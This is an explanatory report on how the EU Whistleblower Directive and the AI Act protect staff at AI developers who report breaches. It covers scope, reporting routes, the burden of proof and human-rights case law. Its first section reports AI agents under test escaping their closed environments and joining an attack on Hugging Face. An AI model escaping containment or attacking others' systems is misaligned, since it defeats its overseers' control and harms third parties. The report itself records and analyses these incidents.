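# Whistleblower protection for employees of AI developers under EU law

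## The people, the rules and the authorities involved

A whistleblower is someone who reports or discloses information about wrongdoing or danger that they obtained through their work. Protection for whistleblowers at companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) in the European Union rests on two laws. The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 (Directive (EU) 2019/1937) obliges member states to protect people from retaliation when they report breaches of EU law in listed areas. Retaliation is any act or omission, prompted by a report, that causes the reporting person unjustified harm, such as dismissal or a blocked promotion. The AI Act of 2024 (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) sets out what companies that develop or use AI must do.

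Since 2 August 2026, the Directive has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act. Before that date, it protected an employee who reported a problem with an AI model only if the problem fell under another listed area, such as product safety or data protection.

### Why regulators depend on insiders

Some staff at a company that trains a large AI model see its pre-release tests, its decisions about which safeguards to build or skip, and its records of what went wrong. A regulator sees the finished product and whatever documents the company hands over. Koivula and Koch, of the campaign groups the Future of Life Institute and the AI Whistleblower Initiative, argue in their guide to the Directive that insiders can supply some of the missing information. They cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which by their figure has brought in more than $6.3 billion in sanctions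 since 2010. But securities fraud is a long-established offence with a sum of money attached, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a tip about an AI model would lead to action.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke out of the closed environments in which OpenAI and Anthropic were testing them and entered other companies' systems. In the best-known case, more than 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI Act requires the companies to report serious incidents to the European Commission, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed in November that they had done so. She added that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e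 Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 6 November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had since changed, as Diário de Notícias reported in *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

Companies' reports about themselves evidently leave gaps. It is less certain that whistleblowers would fill them. Virkkunen also said that the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, and employees cannot report an incident that nobody inside has noticed. Whistleblower protection helps only when someone on the staff knows about an incident and the company has told the regulator nothing, or too little.

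### A regulation, a directive and a voluntary code

The AI Act is a regulation, so the same text binds companies and authorities directly in every member state, without national laws to bring it into effect.

A directive binds the member states, and each must pass a national law to carry it out, a step known as transposition. An employee who loses a job over a report goes to court under that national law. Koivula and Koch write that every member state had adopted a law under the Whistleblower Directive by July 2025, more than three years after the December 2021 deadline. They add that in 2024 the Commission found fault with several of these laws, including their measures against retaliation. Two people at the same company, one in Dublin and one in Lisbon, could therefore report the same breach of the AI Act and receive different protection.

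In addition to these two laws, there is a voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and which was published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories; xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) described Meta as the most prominent company that had not signed.

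A Signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the AI Act. A company that has not signed the Code owes the same duties under the Act and must show by other adequate means that it meets them. An employee who finds that a Signatory has broken a promise in the Code still has to ask whether the company has also broken the Act.

### Which models, and what their providers owe

The duties that matter most here fall on the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. A Californian company counts as a provider if it offers its model in the EU. A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is one that can perform many different tasks and on which other products can run. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the rule of thumb that a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point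 operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025, as published by PPC Land (2025), describe systemic risks as risks specific to the most advanced models that can have a significant impact on the EU market. When enforcement began, the Commission listed these risks as chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

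A model can enter this class in two ways:

- **By computing power.** If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the figure above, the Act presumes that the model matches or exceeds the most advanced ones. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model poses no systemic risk after all. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.
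- **By designation.** The Commission can place a model below the threshold in the class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

The European Commission is reviewing the threshold, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Whatever the outcome, the provider counts the operations itself, so its engineers will know the total before any official does.

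Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page requires providers to keep technical documentation of the model's training, testing and evaluation results. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk. Providers give the technical documentation to the authorities only on request, so a long time can pass before an outsider checks it for false or missing test results.

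Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The European Commission summarises them as follows:

- evaluate the model by standardised methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- track and document serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay;
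- protect both the model and the physical infrastructure behind it against theft and misuse.

Virkkunen has also described testing by outside experts as an obligation, at least for very capable models. The Commission's summary does not include it, so an employee who knows that a company skipped outside tests cannot tell from the summary alone whether that is a breach.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the market from that date, but providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor. Until then, a gap in an older model's file may not be a breach.

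### The AI Office and the national authorities

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission set it up by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). The Commission has exclusive competence over the models themselves, so no national authority can take over a case about a model's safety testing.

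Several authorities supervise AI systems, the finished products that run on models. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the amending law of July 2026, gives the AI Office sole charge of systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the provider of the underlying model, with some exceptions for sectors that have their own supervisors. This includes a chatbot from the company that trained its model. The AI Office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor supervises those that EU institutions use.

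This division fits awkwardly with the Whistleblower Directive, which works through national law and national competent authorities, the public bodies designated to receive reports and follow up on them. Koivula and Koch, writing before August 2026, expected the strongest protection to come from reporting to a national authority, which could then refer the case to Brussels. For a report about a model, this route is indirect, because only the office in Brussels can act on it.

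The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties of model providers since 2 August 2026. Christoph describes its powers as escalating. Under Article 91, the Office can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include the source code. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to comply or to reduce a risk and, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

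These powers are backed by fines of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Fines can reach 7% or €35 million for practices that the Act bans outright, including the "nudification" apps that became illegal on 2 December 2026, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

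The powers over models that Christoph describes do not let officials enter a provider's offices or question its staff. Powers to conduct interviews and inspect premises do exist for AI systems that the AI Office alone supervises, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. For models, the AI Office depends on the provider's answers and its own tests, and an engineer who comes forward can tell it which document to ask for.

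So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to keep its formal powers for when talking is not enough. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain why summaries of their training material were missing, and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55.

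In October, Constantin (2026) wrote in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents' attacks, based on a Euronews report. A month later, Virkkunen was more cautious, telling the Portuguese reporters that requests for information always come first and that investigations are possible. Staffing may be one reason for the slow start. Christoph calls the unit for models with systemic risk small and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

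### Breaches, dangers and leaks

Public debate tends to use "whistleblowing" for three different acts, and EU law treats them differently.

Reporting a breach means telling the employer or an authority that a company has broken a rule. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that a model with systemic risk has inadequate cybersecurity, contrary to Article 55. The employee does not have to prove the breach. They only need to have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and within the Directive's scope, even if it proves wrong.

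A warning about a danger may not count as a report of a breach, because a dangerous act can be legal. Article 55 of the AI Act obliges a provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but some risk will remain even when it has done so. For example, a company might find that its model could help intruders break into computer networks, add filters, document its work and release the model. A researcher there may think the filters far too weak, but a warning to that effect reports a breach only if the mitigation also falls short of what the law requires, and competent people may disagree about whether it does. If the company had skipped the assessment, the breach would be clear. The AI Act has turned many dangers into possible breaches, but largely by prescribing what companies must do about them, so a company can meet its obligations and still misjudge the risk.

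Virkkunen has said that, in her opinion, a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). The Commission's summary of Articles 53 and 55 includes no duty that strict.

The attacks of summer 2026 show how hard the line can be to find. They caused real harm, but Constantin notes that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers it. Part of the difficulty is that the agents were still being tested. The Commission considers that a company can place a model on the market by using it internally, if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. Koivula and Koch still find it unclear whether the Directive protects reports about risks that arise only from internal use. An employee who saw the agents break out might have had to rely on another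 area of EU law, perhaps the security of network and information systems.

Leaking means passing confidential material, whatever its content, to outsiders without permission. Many leaks, such as those of product plans or salary lists, expose no wrongdoing. An employee who sends a falsified test report to an authority is reporting a breach, but sending the same file to a competitor is leaking. The Directive protects public disclosure, including through the press, only under set conditions, and it allows a whistleblower to reveal trade secrets only where that is necessary to expose the breach.

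### Dates, 2019–2026

The dates of the AI Act's passage come from European Sources Online and from Practice Source's *The AI Act has been published in the EU Official Journal* (2024).

- 2019: Whistleblower Directive
- April 2021: Commission's proposal for the AI Act
- December 2021: deadline for transposition of the Directive
- 24 January 2024: decision establishing the AI Office
- 13 March and 21 May 2024: approval of the AI Act by Parliament and Council
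- 2024: dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements; employees' call for a "right to warn"
- 1 August 2024: AI Act in force
- 10 July 2025: Code of Practice
- 2 August 2025: start of the duties for providers of general-purpose AI models
- 24 November 2025: AI Act Whistleblower Tool
- 2 August 2026: start of the AI Office's enforcement powers and of express protection for reports of AI Act breaches

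## 2019–2023: how the Whistleblower Directive protects a person who reports

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) aims to improve the enforcement of other EU laws (Article 1). It entered into force on 16 December 2019, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2019/1937*. It sets minimum standards, so member states may give whistleblowers more protection, but they may not use the Directive to justify reducing protection they already offered.

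The Directive's rules are in its 29 articles. The 110 recitals before them are numbered paragraphs in which the European Union gave its reasons. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital creates no right on its own. This matters to employees because some of the most reassuring statements, such as the one on motive, appear only in the recitals.

### Who can claim protection

Article 4 covers people in the private or public sector who learned of a breach through their work. They include employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, and anyone working under a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. At an AI developer, this includes a freelancer who attacks a model before release to find its weaknesses, and the staff of an outside firm that labels training data. Former staff can claim protection for reporting what they learned in the job, and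 applicants for reporting what they learned during recruitment.

These people all depend on the company for income or a career. Recital 36 gives this dependence as the reason for protecting them, and it leaves out ordinary complainants and bystanders, such as a customer who discovers a dangerous fault in a chatbot.

The company may also target people close to the whistleblower. Article 4(4) therefore extends the protective measures to colleagues and relatives who could face retaliation at work, to businesses that the whistleblower owns or works for, and to facilitators, meaning people who help with the report in a work-related context. A facilitator must be a human being, so a support organisation does not count, as Koivula and Koch point out. Under Recital 89, member states should protect organisations that give whistleblowers confidential advice, but none of the directive's articles includes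 this recommendation.

Nationality does not affect whether the Directive protects someone, but location might, and the articles contain no express rule on it. Koivula and Koch read the Directive as requiring a working relationship governed by EU law, which would cover someone who works in the EU under a foreign contract and someone who works abroad under an EU contract. On that reading, it would not cover an engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract, even if the model that worries her is sold in Europe.

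### What counts as a breach

The Directive protects people who report breaches in the fields listed in Article 2. Ten of these fields are policy areas, among them product safety, transport safety, public health, consumer protection, and the protection of personal data and computer networks. An annex names the laws covered in each area. Article 2 also covers fraud against the EU's finances and breaches relating to the internal market, including breaches of competition, state aid and corporate tax rules. The word "including" in Article 2 leaves it unclear which other internal-market breaches are covered.

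Until the Directive came to cover the AI Act, an AI developer's employee had to fit a concern under one of these headings. Some concerns fit well, such as training a model on medical records without a legal basis, which would breach data protection law. Recital 14 mentions the security and incident-reporting duties of cloud computing services, so an employee might have been able to report a concealed break-in at a company that offers its model as a cloud service. But a company that cut short its tests for dangerous capabilities might have broken none of the listed laws.

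Within the fields it lists, the Directive defines a breach broadly. Article 5 covers unlawful acts and omissions, as well as conduct that appears to comply with the rules but defeats their object or purpose. Now that the AI Act is within scope, this definition could apply to a provider that split one training run between two subsidiaries so that neither reached the threshold of 10^25 operations.

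A reasonable suspicion is enough for a report, which can concern a breach that is very likely to happen or an attempt to hide one. An engineer who sees managers preparing a false test report does not have to wait until they submit it. Under recital 43, protection does not extend to unsubstantiated rumours or information that is already fully public. Under recital 22, member states can send purely personal disputes between colleagues to other procedures.

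### Reasonable grounds and motive

Besides reasonable grounds, Article 6 requires the whistleblower to have used one of the three permitted routes.

Under the reasonable-grounds test, a person who makes a reasonable mistake about the law or the facts is still protected. For example, an engineer who reasonably takes a security failure for a breach of a listed law keeps her protection even if she learns a year later that the law did not apply. The Directive does not specify how much legal research a court may expect of her before she reports, which would have been a serious uncertainty for someone worried about an AI model in 2022.

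People who knowingly report false information lose protection, and member states must provide for penalties against them and compensation for those they harmed.

Recital 32 adds that the reporting person's motive should be irrelevant. An employee who reports a breach out of anger over a missed promotion has the same protection as one who reports it out of conscience. This makes sense given the Directive's purpose, because an authority can use accurate information regardless of who supplies it or why.

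The Directive lets member states decide whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. If someone reports anonymously and the employer later identifies them, the protection applies in full.

### Reporting inside the company or to an authority

Companies with 50 or more workers must set up an internal reporting channel. Those with 50 to 249 workers had until 17 December 2023 to do so. Smaller companies are generally exempt, although many financial firms must have a channel regardless of size, and member states can extend the duty to other small firms after assessing the risks. Headcount is a poor measure of risk in AI development, because a start-up with 40 employees can build a powerful model. Staff at a company without an internal channel can still report directly to an authority.

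The company must keep the whistleblower's identity confidential and appoint an impartial person or department to follow up. It must acknowledge the report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. If it never acknowledges the report, the three months start when the seven days run out. An outside law firm or auditor may run the internal reporting channel. The company must open the channel to its own workers but can decide whether to admit contractors and former staff, so a freelance tester may have legal protection but no internal channel.

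Feedback means information about what the company has done or plans to do about the report, and why. A company can meet the deadline by explaining that it has looked into the matter and closed it.

Article 10 allows an employee to report directly to a competent authority without first reporting to the company. Article 7 requires member states to encourage internal reporting, but only where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the employee sees no risk of retaliation. Recital 62 gives reasons for going outside at once, such as a boss who is involved in the breach or evidence that may disappear.

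The authority, like the company, must normally acknowledge the report within seven days. It then has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases, and it must tell the whistleblower how any investigation ended. An authority that lacks the power to deal with the breach must pass the report to one that has it. Member states may allow authorities to close clearly minor cases, but the authority must give its reasons, and according to recital 103 the whistleblower can challenge the decision in court.

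### Going public

The Directive treats public disclosure much more strictly. Under Article 15, a person who goes public keeps protection only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- She reported to an authority, either directly or after an internal report, and no appropriate action followed within the time limit.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example in an emergency or where the damage could be irreversible.
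- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably not get the breach dealt with, because of particular circumstances such as collusion between the authority and the company.

Under Article 15, an employee whose company ignores her internal report must still report to an authority before going public, unless the danger or the circumstances justify skipping that step. Koivula and Koch describe an unanswered internal report as sufficient, but the article's wording is stricter. The article's first condition for going public is also not met merely because she finds the authority's response too weak. Recital 79 calls for an objective assessment of the response, and even a decision to close a minor case can be appropriate action.

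Recital 45 mentions social media, elected officials, civil society organisations and trade unions as recipients of public disclosures. On that wording, an engineer who sends an internal test report to a member of parliament or an AI safety group has made a public disclosure and needs to meet one of the conditions for protection. National rules can soften this requirement. Article 3(4) preserves national rules on workers' right to consult their union, and Article 15 does not apply where a country has its own system for protecting people who speak directly to the press.

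The condition about danger is the most promising for a warning about an AI model. If the company plans to release the model next week, a three-month wait would end well after the release, and "irreversible damage" seems to fairly describe what could follow if a model helped someone make a biological weapon. It is enough that the breach "may" constitute such a danger. But a lawful release does not qualify, and where experts disagree about the danger, a court would have to decide whether the employee's fear was reasonable.

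### The ban on retaliation and the burden of proof

Article 19 requires member states to prohibit retaliation in any form, including threats and attempts. Its examples include suspension, dismissal, blocked promotions, bad references, harassment, financial loss, damage to a person's reputation on social media, and industry-wide blacklisting. Specialists may fear blacklisting more than dismissal, since only a few companies train the largest models.

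The Directive's first protection is confidentiality. Under Article 16, only the authorised staff who handle a report may learn who made it, or any details that could identify that person, unless the whistleblower expressly agrees or the law requires disclosure in an investigation or court case. On a team of five, though, a manager may be able to guess who made the report from its content.

If the employer does retaliate, the hard part is usually proving why. Suppose an engineer tells the data protection authority on 3 March that her company has trained a model on patients' records without a legal basis. On 20 April the company dismisses her, saying it is restructuring. If she had to prove that the report was the real reason, the best evidence would probably be in her managers' emails, which she cannot see.

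Article 21(5) reverses the burden of proof. The engineer has to establish that she made a report, which the authority's acknowledgement proves, and that she suffered harm, which the letter of dismissal proves. The court must then presume that the company dismissed her in retaliation, and the company must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". It will probably succeed if board papers from January already provided for closing her whole department, but probably fail if she was the only person to go and the plan dates from April.

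The article does not require the employee to show that her managers knew of the report. If they did not know, the company has a good defence, but it will presumably have to prove that too. It can also argue that her report fell outside the Directive, because recital 93 refers to a report made in accordance with the Directive's rules. A report about patients' records is safely within scope, but this argument might well have defeated an engineer's claim over a 2022 report of poor safety testing.

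In *Burden of proof for whistleblower claims must be fully reversed*, the Whistleblowing International Network, a campaign network, criticises the phrase "duly justified grounds", arguing that employers will search for sham reasons and that successful claims will become virtually impossible. Under Recital 93, which is stricter than the article, the employer is expected to show that the measure had no link at all to the report. In its guide for national legislators, *Implementing the EU Directive on Whistleblowing*, the network asks for clear and convincing evidence that the employer would have made the same decision without the report.

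A court can recognise an invented reason, so "virtually impossible" is too strong. The difficulty comes when the reason is real. Say the company discovers that the engineer often worked from abroad without permission, breaking a rule it has never enforced against others. A court could uphold the dismissal if it asked only whether she broke the rule, but a court that follows recital 93 would also ask why the company had started to enforce it.

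### Compensation and penalties

A whistleblower who wins must receive full compensation under national law. Recital 94 mentions reinstatement and compensation for lost past and future income, legal costs, medical treatment, and pain and suffering. Courts must also be able to grant interim relief where appropriate, for instance to halt a dismissal while the case continues. Recital 95 warns that large organisations might make a habit of paying compensation if the law accepts it as a substitute for reinstatement, and a leading AI developer could easily afford to do so.

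Member states must provide free, independent advice and, in certain proceedings, legal aid. They can also choose to provide financial and psychological support during a court case.

Article 23 requires effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for anyone who obstructs reporting, retaliates, brings vexatious lawsuits against a whistleblower or reveals the whistleblower's identity. The Directive sets no amounts, so the penalty for dismissing an engineer who reported a breach of the AI Act depends on the national law implementing the Directive, whereas the AI Act ties the maximum fine for the breach itself to the provider's worldwide turnover.

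### Confidential documents, trade secrets and contracts

AI developers keep much of their work secret, so an employee who reports almost anything of substance will probably break a confidentiality clause. Article 21(2) frees her from liability for this under civil, criminal and employment law if she had reasonable grounds to believe that revealing the information was necessary to expose the breach she reported. If the company sues her for defamation, breach of copyright or disclosure of trade secrets, she can rely on her report to have the case dismissed. Under recital 97, the company must prove that she does not meet the Directive's conditions.

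The exemption covers only the information a person needs to disclose to reveal the breach. An engineer who reports that her company falsified a safety test will need to hand over the test results and perhaps the emails about them. She is unlikely to need to include the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that would let a competitor run the model. She would remain liable under ordinary law for disclosing anything unnecessary. An authority that receives trade secrets may use them only as needed to follow up the report.

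Under Article 21(3), an employee is not liable for acquiring or accessing the information she reports, unless doing so was a criminal offence in its own right. According to Recital 92, she may copy documents to which she has lawful access and take them off the premises, even if her contract forbids it. She is also immune where her conduct raises only questions of civil, administrative or employment law. The recital's examples include reading a colleague's emails and opening files that she does not normally use.

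The Directive does not protect hacking or physical trespass, which remain subject to national criminal law. National law also defines hacking, so the same search through a company's servers could be a crime in one country but not in another. Even if a whistleblower is convicted of breaking into a server, the recital preserves her defence for the report itself, so she would not automatically be liable for what she revealed. Koivula and Koch advise photographing a screen with a private phone, which an employer is less likely to detect than a screenshot, and warn against deleting files.

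Under Article 24, no agreement, policy or condition of employment can waive or limit these rights. The wording is broad enough to cover severance agreements as well as employment contracts, and it expressly includes clauses that commit an employee in advance to settling disputes by private arbitration. A promise never to contact a regulator would therefore not stop a former employee from reporting a breach. But Article 24 protects only the rights that the Directive grants, so it does not help a former employee who has promised not to criticise the company and then calls its lawful strategy reckless in an interview.

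### National security, lawyers and other exclusions

Under Article 3, the Directive does not affect national rules on classified information, confidentiality between lawyers and clients or doctors and patients, the secrecy of judges' deliberations, or criminal procedure. National security remains the responsibility of the member states, and the Directive does not cover reports about defence or security procurement unless other EU law covers them.

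These exclusions will rarely matter to most AI staff, but they could matter a great deal to an engineer who adapts a model for an army and finds that it fails its tests, because the Directive may not cover the contract or the test results. A letter from a company's lawyers may be the clearest proof that the company knew it was breaking the law, but the Directive gives employees no right to disclose the letter if it is privileged under national law. They can still report the underlying facts. Other professional secrets are less of an obstacle, since recital 27 allows members of other professions to reveal information that their rules protect if this is necessary to expose a breach.

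Recital 30 also excludes registered informants whom authorities reward for their information, on the grounds that separate procedures exist for them.

### Human rights and lawful conduct: Guja and Halet

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees freedom of expression, also protects whistleblowers in Europe. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU institution, applies it. The EU drew on the Court's case law when it wrote the Directive, as recital 31 acknowledges. However, protection under the Directive depends on whether someone reported a breach of a listed law, while the Court decides whether the state was justified in restricting or punishing what someone said, or in letting an employer do so.

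In the leading case, Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office dismissed the head of its press department, Iacob Guja, for disclosing evidence, according to Whistleblowing International Network's *Guja v Moldova (ECtHR, 2008)*. The information had reached the press and concerned, among other things, improper conduct by a senior politician. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation of Article 10 and awarded him €10,000 in damages plus costs (*Grand Chamber Judgment Guja v. Moldova*, 2008). According to IRIS Merlin's summary, the judges weighed his freedom to inform the public against his duties to his employer and the employer's right to manage its staff.

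The judgment gave courts six criteria for such cases. The European Court of Human Rights revised them fifteen years later in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023).

| Criterion | Guja (2008) | Halet (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Superior or authority first; the public only as a last resort | Internal reporting still has priority, but exceptions apply, for example if it is ineffective or the information concerns the employer's core activity |
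| Authenticity | The employee must check the information as far as circumstances permit | Same duty; a careful employee keeps protection if the information proves wrong |
| Good faith | Personal grievance or hope of gain weakens the claim | Unchanged |
| Public interest | Illegal conduct or wrongdoing | Unlawful acts carry most weight, then lawful but reprehensible conduct, then matters of public controversy |
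| Harm | Damage to the public authority | All harmful effects, including those on third parties and the public |
| Sanction | Severity of the penalty and its consequences | Combined effect of all sanctions |

The European Court of Human Rights is less generous about motive than the Directive. An employee who reports out of anger over a missed promotion could rely fully on the Directive, but the Court would count her anger against her.

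The Court goes further on the content of a disclosure, as Raphaël Halet's case shows. Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg. In late 2012 he gave a television journalist sixteen documents, fourteen of them tax returns of multinational companies. They became part of the Luxleaks disclosures, which showed how companies had reduced their taxes through legal arrangements with the Luxembourg authorities. PwC dismissed Halet, and the Luxembourg courts convicted him of several offences and fined him €1,000. A colleague had already leaked far more material, and the appeal judges held that Halet's documents added nothing essential or new that could outweigh the harm to PwC.

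A smaller chamber of the Strasbourg court ruled against him in 2021, which alarmed experts on whistleblowing and press freedom, according to Voorhoof (2023). The Grand Chamber reversed that ruling on 14 February 2023 by twelve votes to five. It held that new information can serve the public interest even when a debate is already under way, and that someone may have to raise the alarm several times before anybody acts.

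The judgment also covers employees who object to something lawful. Halet could hardly have complained to his superiors about the tax returns, because preparing them was PwC's normal business and broke no law. The European Court of Human Rights found that an employee in this situation may go directly outside the company and, where necessary, to the media. The Directive has no equivalent rule. A researcher who believes her company is about to release a dangerous model, but accepts that the release is legal, is in much the same position as Halet if releasing such models is the company's normal business.

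However, she could not be confident of winning. She would have to persuade a court that the release was reprehensible, or at least that the public interest in her information was strong enough. The Court had public authorities in mind when it described the weakest category, information that merely feeds a public controversy. It accepted that the conduct of private companies can also be of public interest, but did not say how much weight a mere disagreement with a company's judgement would carry. The revised test of harm could also count against her. If she proved her point by publishing prompts that make a model explain how to build a weapon, the court would have to consider what others might do with those prompts.

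Protection under the Convention is also slow and indirect. Halet's complaint was against Luxembourg, not PwC, and he won more than ten years after handing over the documents. National judges can apply the Court's criteria much earlier, as those in Luxembourg did, but he still lost before them. The Convention sets no deadlines for employers and no general presumption that a dismissal was retaliation. The Court declined Halet's request to define a whistleblower, preferring to decide each case on its circumstances. The commentary *New Wine in Old Bottles* (2023) on Verfassungsblog concluded that the Court "still falls short", and the unpredictability is a weakness for an employee who has to decide in advance whether to speak.

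### Why the Directive protects only reports of listed breaches

The main objection to the Directive is that it protects reports of breaches of listed laws rather than warnings of harm in general, although its first recital refers to people who learn of "threats or harm to the public interest" at work. This limit matters most for new technologies, which can cause harm before legislators have written any rule against it. Employees also have to work out which laws are listed in an annex that runs to many pages. The reasonable-grounds test protects employees who make some kinds of mistake, but it is little help to someone who knows that no law yet covers what she has seen.

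The EU had legal and political reasons for the limit. It can legislate only where the treaties give it the power, and recital 105 cites a series of treaty articles to support the different fields. A general right to warn of danger, unconnected to EU law, would have been difficult to base on any of them. The Directive was also meant to help enforce EU law. eucrim's *Whistleblowing Directive Published* explains that legislators chose areas where they expected reports to help, and according to recital 106, they relied on the evidence available at the time.

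By the end of 2018, a large majority of national delegations could support almost all of the proposed directive, except for its legal basis and scope, according to a paper by the Council of the European Union (2019).

Article 2(2) lets member states protect reports in other areas under national law. The EU can also add laws to the annex, as it did for markets in crypto-assets in 2023 and fluorinated greenhouse gases in 2024. If legislators amend or replace a law already in the annex, the new version is covered automatically. Under recital 107, legislators adopting an entirely new law should specify, where appropriate, that the Directive applies, and should amend the annex where necessary.

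## 2021–2024: how the AI Act came to cover whistleblowers

The AI Act was an entirely new law, and its legislators followed the first half of the advice in recital 107 by specifying that the Directive applies. They did so in one sentence, Article 87, under which the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of people who report them. Recital 172, which Mishcon de Reya's *Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* prints beside the article, adds only that whistleblowers should have protection under EU law. Neither text mentions AI developers or names an authority to receive the reports.

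### Parliament's amendment

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no whistleblower clause. Parliament added one as Article 68e, and the table of amendments on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, shows no corresponding text from the Commission. Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023).

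The whistleblower clause came at the end of a new chapter on remedies. The chapter also gave people the right to complain to a national authority about an AI system, to sue the authority if it ignored the complaint for three months, and to get an explanation when someone used high-risk AI to make a decision about them.

In Parliament's version, national authorities would have enforced the Act, even against "foundation models", its term for large models with many uses. The AI Office could have coordinated joint investigations, but the power to investigate would have stayed with the member states. The Directive suited that plan because it relies on national authorities to receive reports. The final Act gives the Commission exclusive powers over general-purpose models (Article 88), but the whistleblower clause stayed the same. This explains much of why the Directive's national channels fit awkwardly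 with supervision by the Commission.

The clause seems to have caused little argument. The Council of the European Union had approved its own position in December 2022, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023). The Council recorded that in October 2023 the negotiators failed to agree on which systems should count as high-risk. But a note it drew up that autumn lists Articles 60 to 68e as provisionally agreed, with two exceptions. One was the right to sue an inactive authority, which the final Act does not contain.

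Negotiators then agreed on the whole Act at the talks of 6 to 8 December 2023. *Reporting of Breaches and Protection of Reporting Persons* reproduces the version that member states' representatives endorsed on 2 February 2024, which kept Parliament's sentence word for word. The published Act replaces Parliament's word "breaches" with "infringements". This looks like a weak basis for arguing that an infringement is narrower than a breach, because Article 87 applies the Directive as a whole, including its definitions. An employer making that argument might point out that the Directive's definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule while appearing to comply with it.

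Apart from that one word, the negotiators had settled the text three months before the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements in May 2024, so Article 87 cannot have been a response to that dispute.

### Every infringement, but no entry in the annex

Article 87 covers infringements of any part of the Act, including parts that legislators add later. For example, the 2026 amending regulation banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also applies to a provider whose system foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images, if the provider has no reasonable safeguards. From 2 December 2026, when these rules start to apply, an engineer who knows that her company's image generator repeatedly produces such images, and that managers have refused to pay for filters, can report it under Article 87.

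The Act's other complaint procedures would help an employee less. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises AI systems, but it does not protect the complainant from dismissal. Article 89 allows complaints about the provider of a general-purpose model, but only from companies that build their own systems on that model.

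The legislators did not follow the other half of recital 107, which recommends amending the Directive's annex where necessary. The AI Act's closing articles, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amend nine other laws, but not the Whistleblower Directive. The omission is odd, because Article 110 adds the AI Act to the annex of another directive, on collective lawsuits for consumers. Parliament had put that provision and the whistleblower one side by side in 2023, as Amendments 631 and 632. It may have thought a declaration was enough for whistleblowers, or it may have overlooked the annex.

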